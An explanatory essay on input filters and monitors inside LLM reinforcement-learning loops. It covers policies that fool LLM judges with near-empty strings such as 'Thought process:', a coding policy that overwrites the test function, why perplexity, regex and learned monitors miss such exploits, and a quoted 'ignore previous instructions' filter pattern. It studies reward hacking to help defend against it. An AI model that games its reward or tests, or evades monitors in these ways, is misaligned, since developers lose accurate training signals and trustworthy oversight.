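# Input filters inside the reinforcement-learning loop: how a defence becomes part of the reward

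## What does it mean to put an input filter inside a training loop?

Much of the later training of large language models uses reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a scorer grades them, and training makes the higher-graded answers more likely. The scorer is often a language model too, and short or nearly empty strings can fool it. One defence is an input filter, which passes, rewrites or rejects each answer before it reaches the scorer. Such filters come mostly from security work, where they protect a finished model from hostile users without changing the model. Inside a training loop, what the filter does to an answer also changes what the model learns from it.

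### One step of training

The model being trained is called the policy. For any prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible response. In each training step, the program samples responses to a batch of prompts according to those probabilities, and a judge gives each response a numerical reward. The program subtracts a baseline from each reward to get the response's advantage. It then adjusts the policy's weights to make responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The next step samples from the updated policy.

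This is a simplified form of reinforcement learning. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a prompt and its response usually make up the whole episode, and that a single reward covers the entire text. The reward does not indicate which words contributed to it.

The judge can be a reward model, a simple rule or a language model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first teach a model to follow instructions, then collect people's choices between pairs of responses, train a reward model to predict those choices, and optimise the policy against the reward model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward comes from checking the answer, for instance by comparing a maths result with a reference. A simple rule is often enough, but when a correct answer can be worded in too many ways, developers ask a language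 model to compare the response with the reference. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju et al., 2026) defines such an LLM judge broadly, as a function that takes samples plus a context of instructions and criteria and returns a score, a ranking or a choice. In RLVR, the judge usually returns yes or no, which gives a reward of 1 or 0.

Most of the recent experiments on judge exploitation use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which gets its baseline cheaply. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and computes

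advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) uses groups of eight responses. If the judge accepts one response of the eight, that response gets an advantage of about 2.5 and the other seven get about −0.35 each. If it accepts four, each of the four gets about 0.94. If it accepts all eight or none, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. A response's advantage therefore depends on the other responses' scores as well as its own, so a filter that changes one reward changes the advantages of the whole group.

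Developers often use a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty to keep the policy close to its starting point. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those it started with, and the penalty subtracts that divergence, times a weight beta, from the objective the policy is trained to maximise. A larger beta keeps the policy closer to its starting point but leaves less room for it to change in ways that increase reward. Some runs omit the penalty, including those of Lyu and colleagues.

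### A policy that stopped answering

A judge's score is a proxy for what its developers want, and a policy can sometimes raise that score without doing the task. This is reward hacking, which *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) defines as "optimizing the measurement rather than the objective".

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an unusually pure case that the researchers came across by accident. They were training Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, on 30,000 questions from a dataset of web instructions. The judge was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, from the same family and about ten times the size. It received the question, the policy's response and a reference answer, and returned YES or NO. They used REINFORCE, an older and simpler relative of GRPO, with four responses per prompt and a KL weight of 0.01.

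The run collapsed. Responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and the KL divergence surged, neither of which happened in a healthy run. Zhao and colleagues then gave the trained policy 5,000 fresh questions. It replied "Thought Process:" and nothing more to 94.26% of them, and "Let's solve this problem step by step." to another 3%. The judge marked about 90% of these replies correct, so the run would have looked very successful to anyone watching only the reward.

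Zhao and colleagues do not trace how the policy came to do this, but the training step suggests an explanation. Training can reinforce a pattern only if the policy samples it and the judge rewards it. Phrases like "Thought process:" are normal ways to begin a solution, so a policy will presumably sometimes write one and stop. If the judge rewards that response, the next batch will contain slightly more like it. The KL penalty increased as the policy drifted, but with a weight of 0.01 it reduced the reward only slightly.

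Zhao and colleagues tested how common the weakness was by submitting ten such strings as complete answers to a range of judges on five sets of questions. The strings included a blank space, a colon, "Solution" and "Thought process:". The table shows, for some of the judges, the share of these empty answers that each accepted.

| Judge | Average over all strings and question sets | Worst single case |
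|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B-Instruct | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| GPT-o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

Some strings worked far more often than the averages suggest, and a policy needs only one that works. General-Verifier, a model built for this kind of checking, rejected most of the strings almost every time but accepted "Thought process:" on 87% of problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition.

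The judge in the collapsed run, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, did well by the usual measure, agreement with human graders. On 500 ordinary responses, its Cohen's kappa was 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges solve the problem themselves and then compare the reference with their own solution, largely ignoring the response. They have some evidence for this. When they deleted the question from the prompt, the judge's average acceptance rate for empty answers fell from 87.6% to zero on grade-school arithmetic, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on a set of open-ended reasoning questions.

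These judges date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones can be much harder to fool, though perhaps not impossible. Lyu and colleagues tried fourteen patterns on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a 2026 model, and it accepted essentially one.

### What the filters look at

Zhao and colleagues responded by retraining the judge. The alternative is to leave the judge alone and put a filter in front of it.

The oldest of the common filters looks at how predictable the text is. Perplexity is a measure of how badly a reference language model predicts a text, token by token:

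perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log P(token i | the tokens before it) ), for a text of N tokens.

A perplexity of 100 means that the reference model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as an even choice among 100 tokens. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested a filter that blocks any prompt whose perplexity exceeds a threshold, and a variant that checks the text in short windows. They tested the filters against jailbreak suffixes, which are strings of gibberish that an optimiser generates to make a chatbot comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. The filters stopped nearly every attack because gibberish has very high perplexity.

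"Thought process:" is ordinary English. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) searched for strings that flip a judge's verdict and that a policy might plausibly write. The strings they found had perplexities between 1 and 100, compared with a million or more for optimised strings. Some filters also set a lower limit on perplexity. The filter in *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2025) uses the small model GPT-2 and flags text with a perplexity below 5 or above 100, as well as text whose perplexity varies too much between windows of 50 tokens. A three-token answer fits in a single window, so the tests for variation can never catch it.

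A second type of filter cleans the text by removing special tokens (the reserved markers that separate the parts of a chat) and standardizing odd whitespace. When Li and colleagues applied this filter to strings that fooled the judge Qwen3-30B, it did not make them less effective, and their success rate went from 96% to 97%.

Rules against known patterns are blunter. *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* lists regular expressions for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" and "maximum score". One of its rules matches any line with two runs of hyphens, which would also catch the divider row of an ordinary table. Li and colleagues tried a strict filter that removed every string containing an unusual symbol, a chat-role marker, a lead-in such as "answer" or a verdict word. The success rate of the remaining strings dropped from 30.4% to 1.4% against Omni-Judge, a specialised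 maths judge, but only from 98.3% to 94.5% against Qwen3-30B. Plain words also fool Qwen3-30B, and it's hard to write rules against them. The single word "Okay," with its comma, flipped its verdict on between 50% and 87% of wrong answers, depending on the question set.

The last type is a learned classifier that reads the response and estimates whether something is wrong with it. Researchers usually call such a detector a monitor. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), a language model scores each response from 0 to 10 for reward hacking. It is instructed to judge what the response does and to distrust the response's comments about itself. A monitor becomes a filter in the loop once its flag changes the training signal.

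Filters of these types also differ in what they do with a suspicious response. A rewriting filter alters the response and sends it on, for example by stripping whitespace or by paraphrasing, which Jain and colleagues also tested. A rejecting filter stops the response. The detectors in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025), for example, compute a suspicion score and block anything above a threshold before it reaches the judge.

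Whether the filter rewrites or rejects a response is mostly a matter of convenience in a deployed system, but in training it determines what the policy learns. If the filter rewrites the response, the judge scores the cleaned text, but the update still acts on the tokens the policy wrote, so the policy isn't penalised for the junk the filter removed and can keep producing it. If the filter rejects the response, there is no score, and the developer must either assign a low one or drop the response from the update.

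### Two errors and one confusing name

A filter errs when it passes a response it should have stopped (a missed exploit) or stops a legitimate one (a false rejection). The judge, which scores what the filter passes, errs when it rewards a wrong or empty response (a false acceptance). An exploit that the filter is meant to catch earns a reward only if the filter misses it and the judge accepts it.

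In practice, filters often miss attacks and flag harmless inputs. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) tested several defences for LLM judges against an automated search for attacks, which succeeded 58% of the time against a perplexity check and 42% of the time against all the defences together. Jain and colleagues found that their perplexity filters flagged about one in ten normal instructions, a rate they considered untenable for a filter that discards whatever it flags.

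Papers in this literature use "false-positive rate" for opposite kinds of error. For Zhao and colleagues, Li and colleagues, and Lyu and colleagues, a false positive is a bad answer that a judge accepts, so a high rate means that bad answers earn reward. For Jain and colleagues, it is a good input that a filter flags, so a high rate means that the filter throws away good inputs. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), a study of answer checkers for mathematics, uses "false negatives" for correct answers that a rule-based checker marks wrong. These errors hurt the policy in much the same way as a filter's false rejections.

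### Fixed responses and moving ones

All the error rates so far come from static tests. A researcher collects a set of responses, runs the filter or the judge over them and counts the mistakes. A stricter threshold changes the counts but not the responses.

During training, the filter's decisions at one step help set the rewards, which set the advantages used to update the policy. The updated policy then generates the responses that the filter receives at the next step. In the runs by Lyu and colleagues, this cycle repeated 300 times, with 256 new responses each time.

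The mix of responses can change greatly during training. Before any training, Lyu and colleagues sampled 174,760 responses from their small policy and found 19 that matched any of their fourteen hacking patterns. A filter tested on that sample would have had almost nothing to catch, so it would have looked fine whatever its weaknesses. By the end of training, a different model, Zhao and colleagues' collapsed policy, wrote almost nothing except such patterns.

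Even static tests give different results when the responses change. When Li and colleagues submitted their strings as whole answers, at least one string fooled Omni-Judge on 96% or more of the problems in three of four question sets. When they appended the strings to complete but wrong solutions, the average rate was 58%. They treat a GRPO run, in which the policy receives no attack strings and has to find exploits itself, as another separate test, and they do not treat the 96% figure as a forecast of how often a policy would produce such outputs.

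Jain and colleagues tested whether an attacker who knew about the perplexity filter could evade it by manually adding a perplexity term to the attack's objective. The optimiser then available could not produce strings that were both fluent and effective. When the attacker is a policy being trained with reinforcement learning, it writes fluent text by default. If the developer also lets the filter's result affect the reward, nobody has to add a separate term, because the filter already influences every update.

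## What does the policy maximise once a filter decides what gets scored?

Suppose a filter rejects some responses and the developer gives every rejected response the same fixed score. Let r be the judge's score for a response, g the filter's decision (1 if the response passes, 0 if it doesn't) and ρ the rejection score. The training program then works with

R = g·r + (1 − g)·ρ.

R is the effective reward. A response that passes earns whatever the judge gives it. A rejected one earns ρ, however highly the judge would have scored it. Only R goes into the advantages and the weight update, so a zero from the filter and a zero from the judge have the same effect on the policy. Adding a filter therefore gives the policy a new reward function to maximise. (Dropping rejected responses is a different case, because then they contribute no number to the update.)

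### The best policy under a KL penalty

With a KL penalty of weight β, training looks for the policy π that maximises

(average R over π's responses) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π_ref is the starting policy. For any one prompt this problem has an exact solution, which gives each response y the probability

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z.

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read this as Bayes' rule, with the starting policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence. The KL divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref), so collecting terms turns the objective into β·log Z − β·KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second reaches its maximum, zero, only when π equals π*, so π* maximises the objective.

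Dividing the formula for one response a by the formula for another response b removes Z:

π*(a)/π*(b) = π_ref(a)/π_ref(b) · exp( (R(a) − R(b)) / β ).

*GARDO* (2025), which proposes a training method for diffusion models, uses this ratio to explain reward hacking. If the scorer gives a worse sample a higher score than a better one, the optimal policy favours the worse sample by a factor that grows exponentially with the score gap.

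A filter changes R only for the responses it rejects. If a and b both pass, R(a) − R(b) is the difference between the judge's scores, so the filter doesn't affect the ratio of a's probability to b's. Blocking one exploit therefore leaves the odds between the remaining exploits and the honest answers unchanged. The blocked exploit's probability is spread over the remaining responses, which all grow by the same factor, so an exploit that was twice as common as honest answers gains twice as much probability as they do.

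Korbak and colleagues describe the extreme case, a dialogue system that must never produce a curse word. Its target distribution assigns zero probability to strings that contain one, and all other strings keep their original relative probabilities. They count this as an advantage because the filter doesn't damage the rest of the model's output. But a filter against exploits also preserves the relative probabilities of the exploits it misses.

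### An example with three responses

In a made-up example, a policy can give an honest answer, use exploit A or use exploit B. The filter detects A and scores it 0, but misses B.

| | Honest | Exploit A | Exploit B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 98% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Judge's score | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Optimum at β = 0.1, no filter | 25% | 56% | 19% |
| Optimum at β = 0.1, A rejected | 57% | under 0.01% | 43% |
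| Optimum at β = 0.05, no filter | 0.2% | 75% | 25% |
| Optimum at β = 0.05, A rejected | 0.9% | about 0% | 99% |

The third row starts with a weight for each kind of answer, which is its starting probability multiplied by exp(score/0.1). Honest answers get 0.98 × e⁵, or about 145. A gets 0.015 × e¹⁰, or about 330, and B gets about 110. Dividing each weight by the total of 586 gives the shares. Rejecting A cuts its weight from 330 to 0.015 and does not change the other two.

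At β = 0.1 the filter reduces exploits from 75% of responses to 43%. Of the 56 percentage points that A loses, 32 go to honest answers and 24 to B. Honest answers are 1.32 times as likely as B with or without the filter. At β = 0.05 the same filter barely helps, reducing exploits from 99.8% to 99.1%. Scoring A at −1 instead of 0 wouldn't help either. It would change B's share by less than 0.01 percentage points, because A has almost no probability left to lose.

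The general condition is that a missed exploit overtakes the honest answers when

(score advantage) / β > log( honest starting probability / exploit's starting probability ).

For B the right-hand side is log 196, or 5.3, so B overtakes once β falls below about 0.095. A filter's value at the optimum therefore depends on how common the exploits it misses were at the start and how far the judge scores them above honest work. The score advantage usually matters more. Halving B's starting probability halves its odds against honest answers, but at β = 0.05 an extra 0.1 of score multiplies those odds by more than seven. At the same β, an exploit with B's score advantage that the starting policy wrote once in 22,000 responses would end up about as common as honest answers.

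The result depends heavily on the honest score of 0.5, which suits a judge that grades on a scale. A yes/no judge gives a correct answer 1, the same score as a successful exploit. Suppose half of the honest answers are correct and the rest score 0. At β = 0.1 the optimum is then 96% correct answers and about 4% exploits, and blocking A leaves about 1% exploits. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, point out that responses with equal rewards keep their starting odds relative to one another, however small β is.

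If the policy never answers a question correctly, exploits are the only responses that score 1. They make up 99.8% of the optimal policy's responses, and after the filter blocks exploit A, exploit B alone makes up 99%. So with a yes/no judge, an incomplete filter helps most on questions the policy can already answer and hardly at all on those it can't. Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation only on hard problems, although they attribute this to the larger advantage that GRPO gives to a rare success.

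### Filters that rewrite the response

If the filter rewrites a response y as T(y) before the judge scores it, the effective reward is r(T(y)), and the optimal policy is proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(r(T(y))/β).

Two responses that T turns into the same text get the same reward, so their odds relative to each other stay the same as in the starting policy. If the starting policy attaches a stray marker to one in ten of its answers and T strips the marker, the optimal policy still attaches it to one in ten. A developer who later deploys the model without T will see the markers again.

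If T turns an exploit into text that the judge scores at 0, the optimum is the same as if the filter had rejected the exploit and scored it 0. In the example above, that is again 57% honest answers and 43% B. An exploit that T leaves intact keeps its full reward.

Lyu and colleagues' training set-up contains a rule of this kind, though not as a defence. Maths models usually put the final result in a box, and the judge receives only the contents of the last box, or the last 1,000 characters of the response if there is no box. For an ordinary solution, this removes all the working, so a correct number gets the same reward after nonsense as after a valid derivation. The exploits that Lyu and colleagues seeded contain no box and are at most 1,000 characters long, so the judge receives each one in full.

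Rewriting can even assemble an exploit. If T deletes a banned phrase in a single pass, a response with one copy of the phrase inserted inside another will still contain the phrase afterwards. A policy is unlikely to find this trick by sampling, but if it did, the reward would reinforce it.

### Filters that only write to a log

A filter can also log its decisions without changing any reward, in which case R = r and the filter has no effect on the gradient. The developer can still use the log to select among policies, for instance by keeping the checkpoint with the fewest flags or by abandoning a run and starting another. This selection acts on whole policies and happens a few times in a project instead of at every update.

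*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that discarding models that fail a misalignment test is very different from training models to pass it. Suppose that 10% of training attempts produce an aligned model, and that the test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones. If a developer discards every model that fails and tries again with a new idea, the model that finally passes has a 50% chance of being aligned, by Bayes' rule. If the developer instead adds a penalty for failing the test to the training objective, and a small change in the weights is enough to pass, the chance probably stays near 10%.

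The 50% figure assumes that attempts are independent. On these numbers, a developer would need between five and six full runs on average to get one that passes, and in practice would choose each new attempt based on the last. Checkpoints from a single run are even less independent. A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, disputes the sharp division between training and validation signals, because ordinary training objectives already correlate with alignment to some degree. Still, restarting a run a few times puts much less pressure on a filter than thousands of gradient updates do.

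### Runs that stop short of the optimum

The formula describes the end point of unlimited training for a policy that can represent any distribution. Real runs are much shorter. Zhao and colleagues' collapsed run used β = 0.01. At that value, an exploit that scores 0.5 higher than honest answers would become more likely than them at the optimum, even if its starting probability were one in 10²¹. No run would sample an exploit that rare, so the exploit a run finds first can be quite different from the one that dominates the optimum.

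Training can also change the odds that the formula treats as fixed. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) tested this in *Wrong the Same Way* on a problem small enough to compute every probability exactly. A transformer with about 100,000 parameters learned single-digit multiplication on 64 prompts, with 100 possible two-digit answers. For each prompt, the verifier accepted the correct answer and one designated wrong answer. The researchers varied how many prompts shared the same wrong answer while keeping the verifier's overall error rate constant.

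The formula predicts that the share of accepted answers that are wrong, averaged over prompts, will stay at its starting value of about 13%. With GRPO and no KL penalty, it fell by 10 percentage points when a different wrong answer was accepted on each prompt and rose by 66 points when the same one was accepted on all prompts. This happens because all prompts share one set of weights. Training on a prompt where a wrong answer is accepted makes that answer more likely on every prompt, while training on a prompt where it is rejected makes it less likely. When Li, Pandey and Chen gave each prompt its own copy of the network, the effect of sharing a wrong answer disappeared.

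This matters for filters because strings such as "Thought process:" work on many prompts at once. If a filter misses one of them, constant odds may well understate how far it spreads. Li, Pandey and Chen also compared two repairs that removed equal numbers of verifier errors. Blocking the shared wrong answer left the policy up to 38 points more accurate than blocking the scattered ones. Their network is tiny and they planted the wrong answers themselves, so the effect sizes may not carry over to language models. Even in their set-up, the direction of the effects depended partly on the learning rate.

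A KL penalty pulled their policy back towards the formula. But with one wrong answer per prompt, raising the penalty coefficient β to 0.3 also removed the useful suppression, and accuracy fell from 98% to 82%.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) note in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that recent work sometimes omits the penalty. Korbak and colleagues show that the optimal policy then puts all its probability on the highest-scoring responses. In the three-response example, these are all exploits, with or without the filter. Li, Pandey and Chen show that when responses have equal scores, plain gradient training favours whichever is already more common, so A would tend to crowd out B until a filter blocked A.

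The formula can also be run backwards to check what a policy was really trained on. Rearranged, it says that

R(y) = β · log( π*(y) / π_ref(y) ) + a constant.

In the example with A rejected and β = 0.1, B's probability rises from 0.5% to 43% and A's falls from 1.5% to almost zero. Putting these changes into the formula gives B a reward 0.5 above the honest answers' and A a reward 0.5 below it. These match the effective rewards, not the judge's scores, which were 1 for both exploits.

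Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) built a practical version for large models in *IR³*. They trained a network to identify which response in a set came from the trained policy, when all the others came from the starting policy, and used the network's scores to estimate the reward. The estimates correlated with the true training rewards at 0.89 or higher. The method should also reveal a filter's rejections as unexpectedly low rewards, although more than one reward function can explain the same policy.

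### Formal results on proxy rewards

A filtered judge is still a proxy for what the developer wants, so general results about proxies apply to it. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy and a true reward hackable if some change of policy raises the expected value of one while lowering the other's. They prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, a pair is unhackable only if one reward is constant or both rank every policy in the same order. The result still holds when the set includes only policies that already score well on the proxy.

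Expected reward is linear in the probability the policy gives each response. If the proxy ranks even one pair of responses the wrong way round, moving a little probability from the better response to the worse one raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. Either kind of filter error can cause such a misranking. The filter may miss an exploit that outscores an honest answer, or it may wrongly reject a good answer and so place it below a mediocre one that passed.

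The theorem has an exception for finite sets of policies, where a proxy can be safe without matching the true ranking exactly. The exception applies to a developer choosing among ten saved checkpoints, but a given filter isn't guaranteed to be one of the safe proxies. Skalse and colleagues also stress that "*hackability* is far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition covers only whether a harmful improvement exists, whereas the KL formula gives the probability it would receive.

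*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw et al., 2024) uses a less demanding definition. A proxy has to correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of some base policy, and hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the base policy's. The three-response example shows that a filter can produce the required correlation without preventing hacking. If an honest answer is truly worth 0.5 and an exploit 0, the judge's raw score has a correlation of −1 with the true value on the starting policy's responses, because the judge scores exploits above honest answers. With the filter, the correlation is about +0.5. Yet optimising the filtered score at β = 0.05 lowers the average true value from 0.49 to less than 0.01.

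In *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, a talk on this work, Laidlaw recommends replacing the KL penalty with one based on the chi-squared divergence, which depends on the squares of the probability ratios instead of their logarithms. It did better than KL in experiments across five environments. The example suggests that this is because, with a penalty proportional to the chi-squared divergence, a response's gain over its starting probability grows linearly with its reward, not exponentially. At weights of 0.1 and 0.05, the missed exploit B would make up only about 2% and 3% of responses. The weights of the two penalties aren't directly comparable, though, and B still takes over if the chi-squared weight is small enough.

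Before most of this theory, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the damage directly in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They treated a large reward model's score as the true score, trained smaller models to imitate it, and optimised GPT-3-era policies against the smaller models. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the true score rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the curve fitted d·(a − b·log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b depend on the reward model. A KL penalty worked like early stopping, in that it ended the movement sooner but did not improve the true score at any given distance from the start.

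Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives one. With M human comparisons and a limit of K on the KL divergence, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and K. The law closely fitted experiments that used up to 300,000 comparisons and in which a 70-billion-parameter model defined the true reward. Increasing the KL divergence beyond about log M therefore brings no gain and risks a loss, and doubling the data raises that threshold by only about 0.7.

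Their upper bound holds for any use of the comparisons, not just for fitting a reward model. So within their model, a filter built from the same comparisons as the judge cannot raise the bound. To raise it, the filter would need information about bad responses that the comparisons don't contain.

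## Why does a filter's score on a fixed test set not predict how it does in training?

Developers usually choose a filter by its error rates on a fixed test set. Those rates depend on which bad responses the set contains, and during training the policy produces more of whichever bad responses earn reward.

### What a filtering test measures

Li and colleagues' strict string filter cut Omni-Judge's false acceptances to 1.4% but barely changed Qwen3-30B's, because different strings fool the two judges. Most of those that fool Omni-Judge, a Llama-based model, imitate chat markup, which a filter can recognise, whereas Qwen3-30B falls for ordinary words that also appear in real solutions.

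Li and colleagues got the 1.4% error rate by removing strings from the test pool to find out which kinds caused the errors. No one could use the same rules to filter real responses, because they would reject any solution containing the word "answer" or "no".

The rates also depend on how many strings the tester tries, because Li and colleagues count an attack on a question as successful if at least one string in the pool flips the verdict. Against Llama-3.3-70B on competition maths problems, trying only the top-ranked string succeeded on 32.7% of questions, trying the top ten succeeded on 61.5%, and trying all 936 succeeded on 99.85%. A policy that settles on one string would succeed on about 33% of questions. To get close to 99.85%, it would need to learn which string works on which question, and a static test doesn't show whether it will.

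Two static tests of the same judge can also disagree. Zhao and colleagues found that General-Verifier accepted one of their ten strings on 87% of AIME problems. Li and colleagues ran a ten-string baseline taken from that work on the same judge and recorded no false acceptances on AIME. They do not explain the difference, though the wording of the judge's prompt is an obvious possible cause. In their training runs, policies exploited General-Verifier all five times, although the strings that Li and colleagues discovered had fooled it on fewer than 4% of the problems in each question set. Policies did not exploit Omni-Judge, which had done far worse in static testing, because the small model being trained never wrote the strings that fool it.

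### Perplexity and the text a policy writes

Perplexity filters have the best results on fixed test sets, but these results don't carry over to training. Strings made by gradient optimisation have perplexities of a million or more, while those that Li and colleagues sampled from a language model's predictions stay below about 100. A threshold of 1,000 would therefore stop all the gradient-optimised strings and none of the sampled ones.

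A perplexity filter can score well on a fixed test set by catching strings that the policy would almost never write in training. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of a string's token probabilities, so a three-token string with a perplexity of one million has a probability of (10⁻⁶)³, or 10⁻¹⁸, under the reference model. A three-token string with a perplexity of 10 has a probability of one in a thousand. If the policy's probabilities are similar to the reference model's, a run that samples 100,000 responses will begin about a hundred of them with the second string and will almost certainly never produce the first. Training reinforces only what the policy samples, so it would not reinforce the first string even without the filter.

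This argument assumes that the policy keeps writing fluent text. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) dropped this assumption in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*. They trained an attack model using GRPO without a KL penalty, and applied a fixed token substitution that turned its output into nonsense before the reward model scored it. Their main target, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, ranked first on RewardBench 2, a static benchmark for reward models.

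| Text given to the reward model | Mean reward | Share scoring above GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reference answers by GPT-5 | +17.48 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% |
| Nonsense after training, first substitution | +33.64 | 97.6% |
| Nonsense after training, second substitution | +43.78 | 100% |

A developer who tested this reward model on random gibberish would have found it perfectly robust. Testing it on the attack model's nonsense before training would have given nearly the same impression. With the second substitution, those responses averaged −18.15 and about 1% beat the reference answer, but after training all 800 did. A test set of shorter nonsense would also have missed the problem, because with the first substitution, responses cut off at 1,792 tokens averaged about +7, while the full 2,048 tokens averaged more than +30.

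Zhang and colleagues did not put a filter in front of the reward model. A perplexity threshold, which is meant to catch gibberish, might well catch much of this text. But the text is very repetitive, and language models predict repeated fragments well, so its average perplexity over 2,000 tokens could be lower than a reader would expect. An ordinary policy also has no substitution step between its output and the judge, and would have to drift far from natural text to write anything similar. The study is better evidence that a static sample reveals little about a reward model than it is of what policies tend to write.

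Security researchers have found the same problem in filters and other defences for finished models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 published defences and beat most of them more than 90% of the time, although attack success rates for the majority had originally been reported as near zero.

### A coding task with a loophole

Those attackers set out to break something, whereas a policy in training only produces responses and is reinforced for the ones that get high reward. Experiments that add a monitor to an otherwise ordinary training run are therefore more relevant. The most thorough are in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, by Wong, Engels and Nanda.

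Their policy is Qwen3-4B, a small open model, which answers without writing out its reasoning first. It trains on 992 medium and hard exercises from the programming site LeetCode. A response earns 0.5 points if its code compiles and another 3 if the code passes all the tests. The prompt includes the name of the function that will run the tests. If the response defines a function with the same name, it overwrites the real one, so the policy can substitute tests that always pass. Nothing in the prompt suggests doing this, and the researchers did not fine-tune the policy to do it.

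Each run lasted 400 steps of GRPO, with 16 responses to each of 16 problems per step and a small KL weight of 0.001. The researchers ran every experiment with ten random seeds. They counted a run as hacked if exploits came to outnumber correct solutions or the rate of correct solutions fell below half its starting value. Without a monitor, all ten runs were hacked.

In this set-up, the unit tests are the judge and the LLMs that Wong and colleagues added are monitors. In the basic experiment, a response lost 3 points if its reward-hacking score was above a threshold, the same number of points awarded for a correct solution. Before training, the researchers tested four monitors on a fixed set of 1,577 responses.

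| Monitor | Accuracy | Share of hacks caught | False rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 85.7% | 67.3% | 3.5% |
| GLM 5.1 | 85.2% | 67.0% | 4.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 87.1% | 84.2% | 11.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 92.3% | 87.1% | 4.7% |

Wong and colleagues describe the four as performing similarly, which slightly understates Kimi K2.5's lead. Qwen3 235B and GLM 5.1 make a clean comparison because they match on both kinds of error, yet they led to different results in training. Once the researchers had closed the loophole, policies trained with GLM 5.1 as the monitor solved 19.4% of the test problems, while those trained with Qwen3 235B solved 12.7%, barely more than before training.

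More capable monitors generally lost less accuracy during training, though the researchers acknowledge that this pattern is tentative because it rests on only four models. Capability also does not explain all the differences between monitors. Letting them reason before scoring helped Qwen3 235B but hurt GLM 5.1.

*From Accuracy to Robustness* reported a similar mismatch in maths answer checkers in 2025. The researchers used a small model to re-examine answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. Fine-tuning this model on labelled examples raised its precision from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62 in static tests. In training, however, the policy learned to hack the fine-tuned model. That policy's best checkpoint averaged 55.6% on maths benchmarks, compared with 57.3% for the policy trained with the original model.

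A monitor can also be accurate overall and still reward hacking more than honest attempts from the start. In the coding task, a successful hack earns, on average, 3.5 points minus 3 times the chance that the monitor catches it. An honest attempt succeeds about 35% of the time at the stage when hacking usually breaks out, so it earns about 1.55 points minus 3 times the chance of a false rejection. With Qwen3 235B's static error rates, a hack is worth 1.48 points and an honest attempt 1.45, so the policy gains nothing by being honest even though the monitor is 86% accurate. The figures for GLM 5.1 are almost the same, 1.49 and 1.42, so this cannot explain why the two diverged.

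### Random errors and learnable errors

Wong and colleagues separated accuracy from vulnerability by simulating monitors that a policy cannot learn to evade. They took the true label of each response, hack or not, and flipped a random share of the labels. The simulated monitors, at 90% and 70% accuracy, matched or beat the real ones at both suppressing hacking and preserving what the policy learned about programming.

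The arithmetic is enough to explain the 90% monitor's result, since it makes a hack worth 0.8 points and an honest attempt 1.25. The 70% monitor's result is more puzzling. It misses 30% of hacks and wrongly penalises 30% of honest attempts, so a hack is worth 1.40 points and an honest attempt only 0.65. By this calculation its incentive is much worse than Qwen3 235B's, yet it did no worse in training. Most runs with the real monitors still ended in hacking, so matching them doesn't show that a monitor that is wrong 30% of the time is good enough. It does suggest that the real monitor's extra accuracy on the static test helped little once training began.

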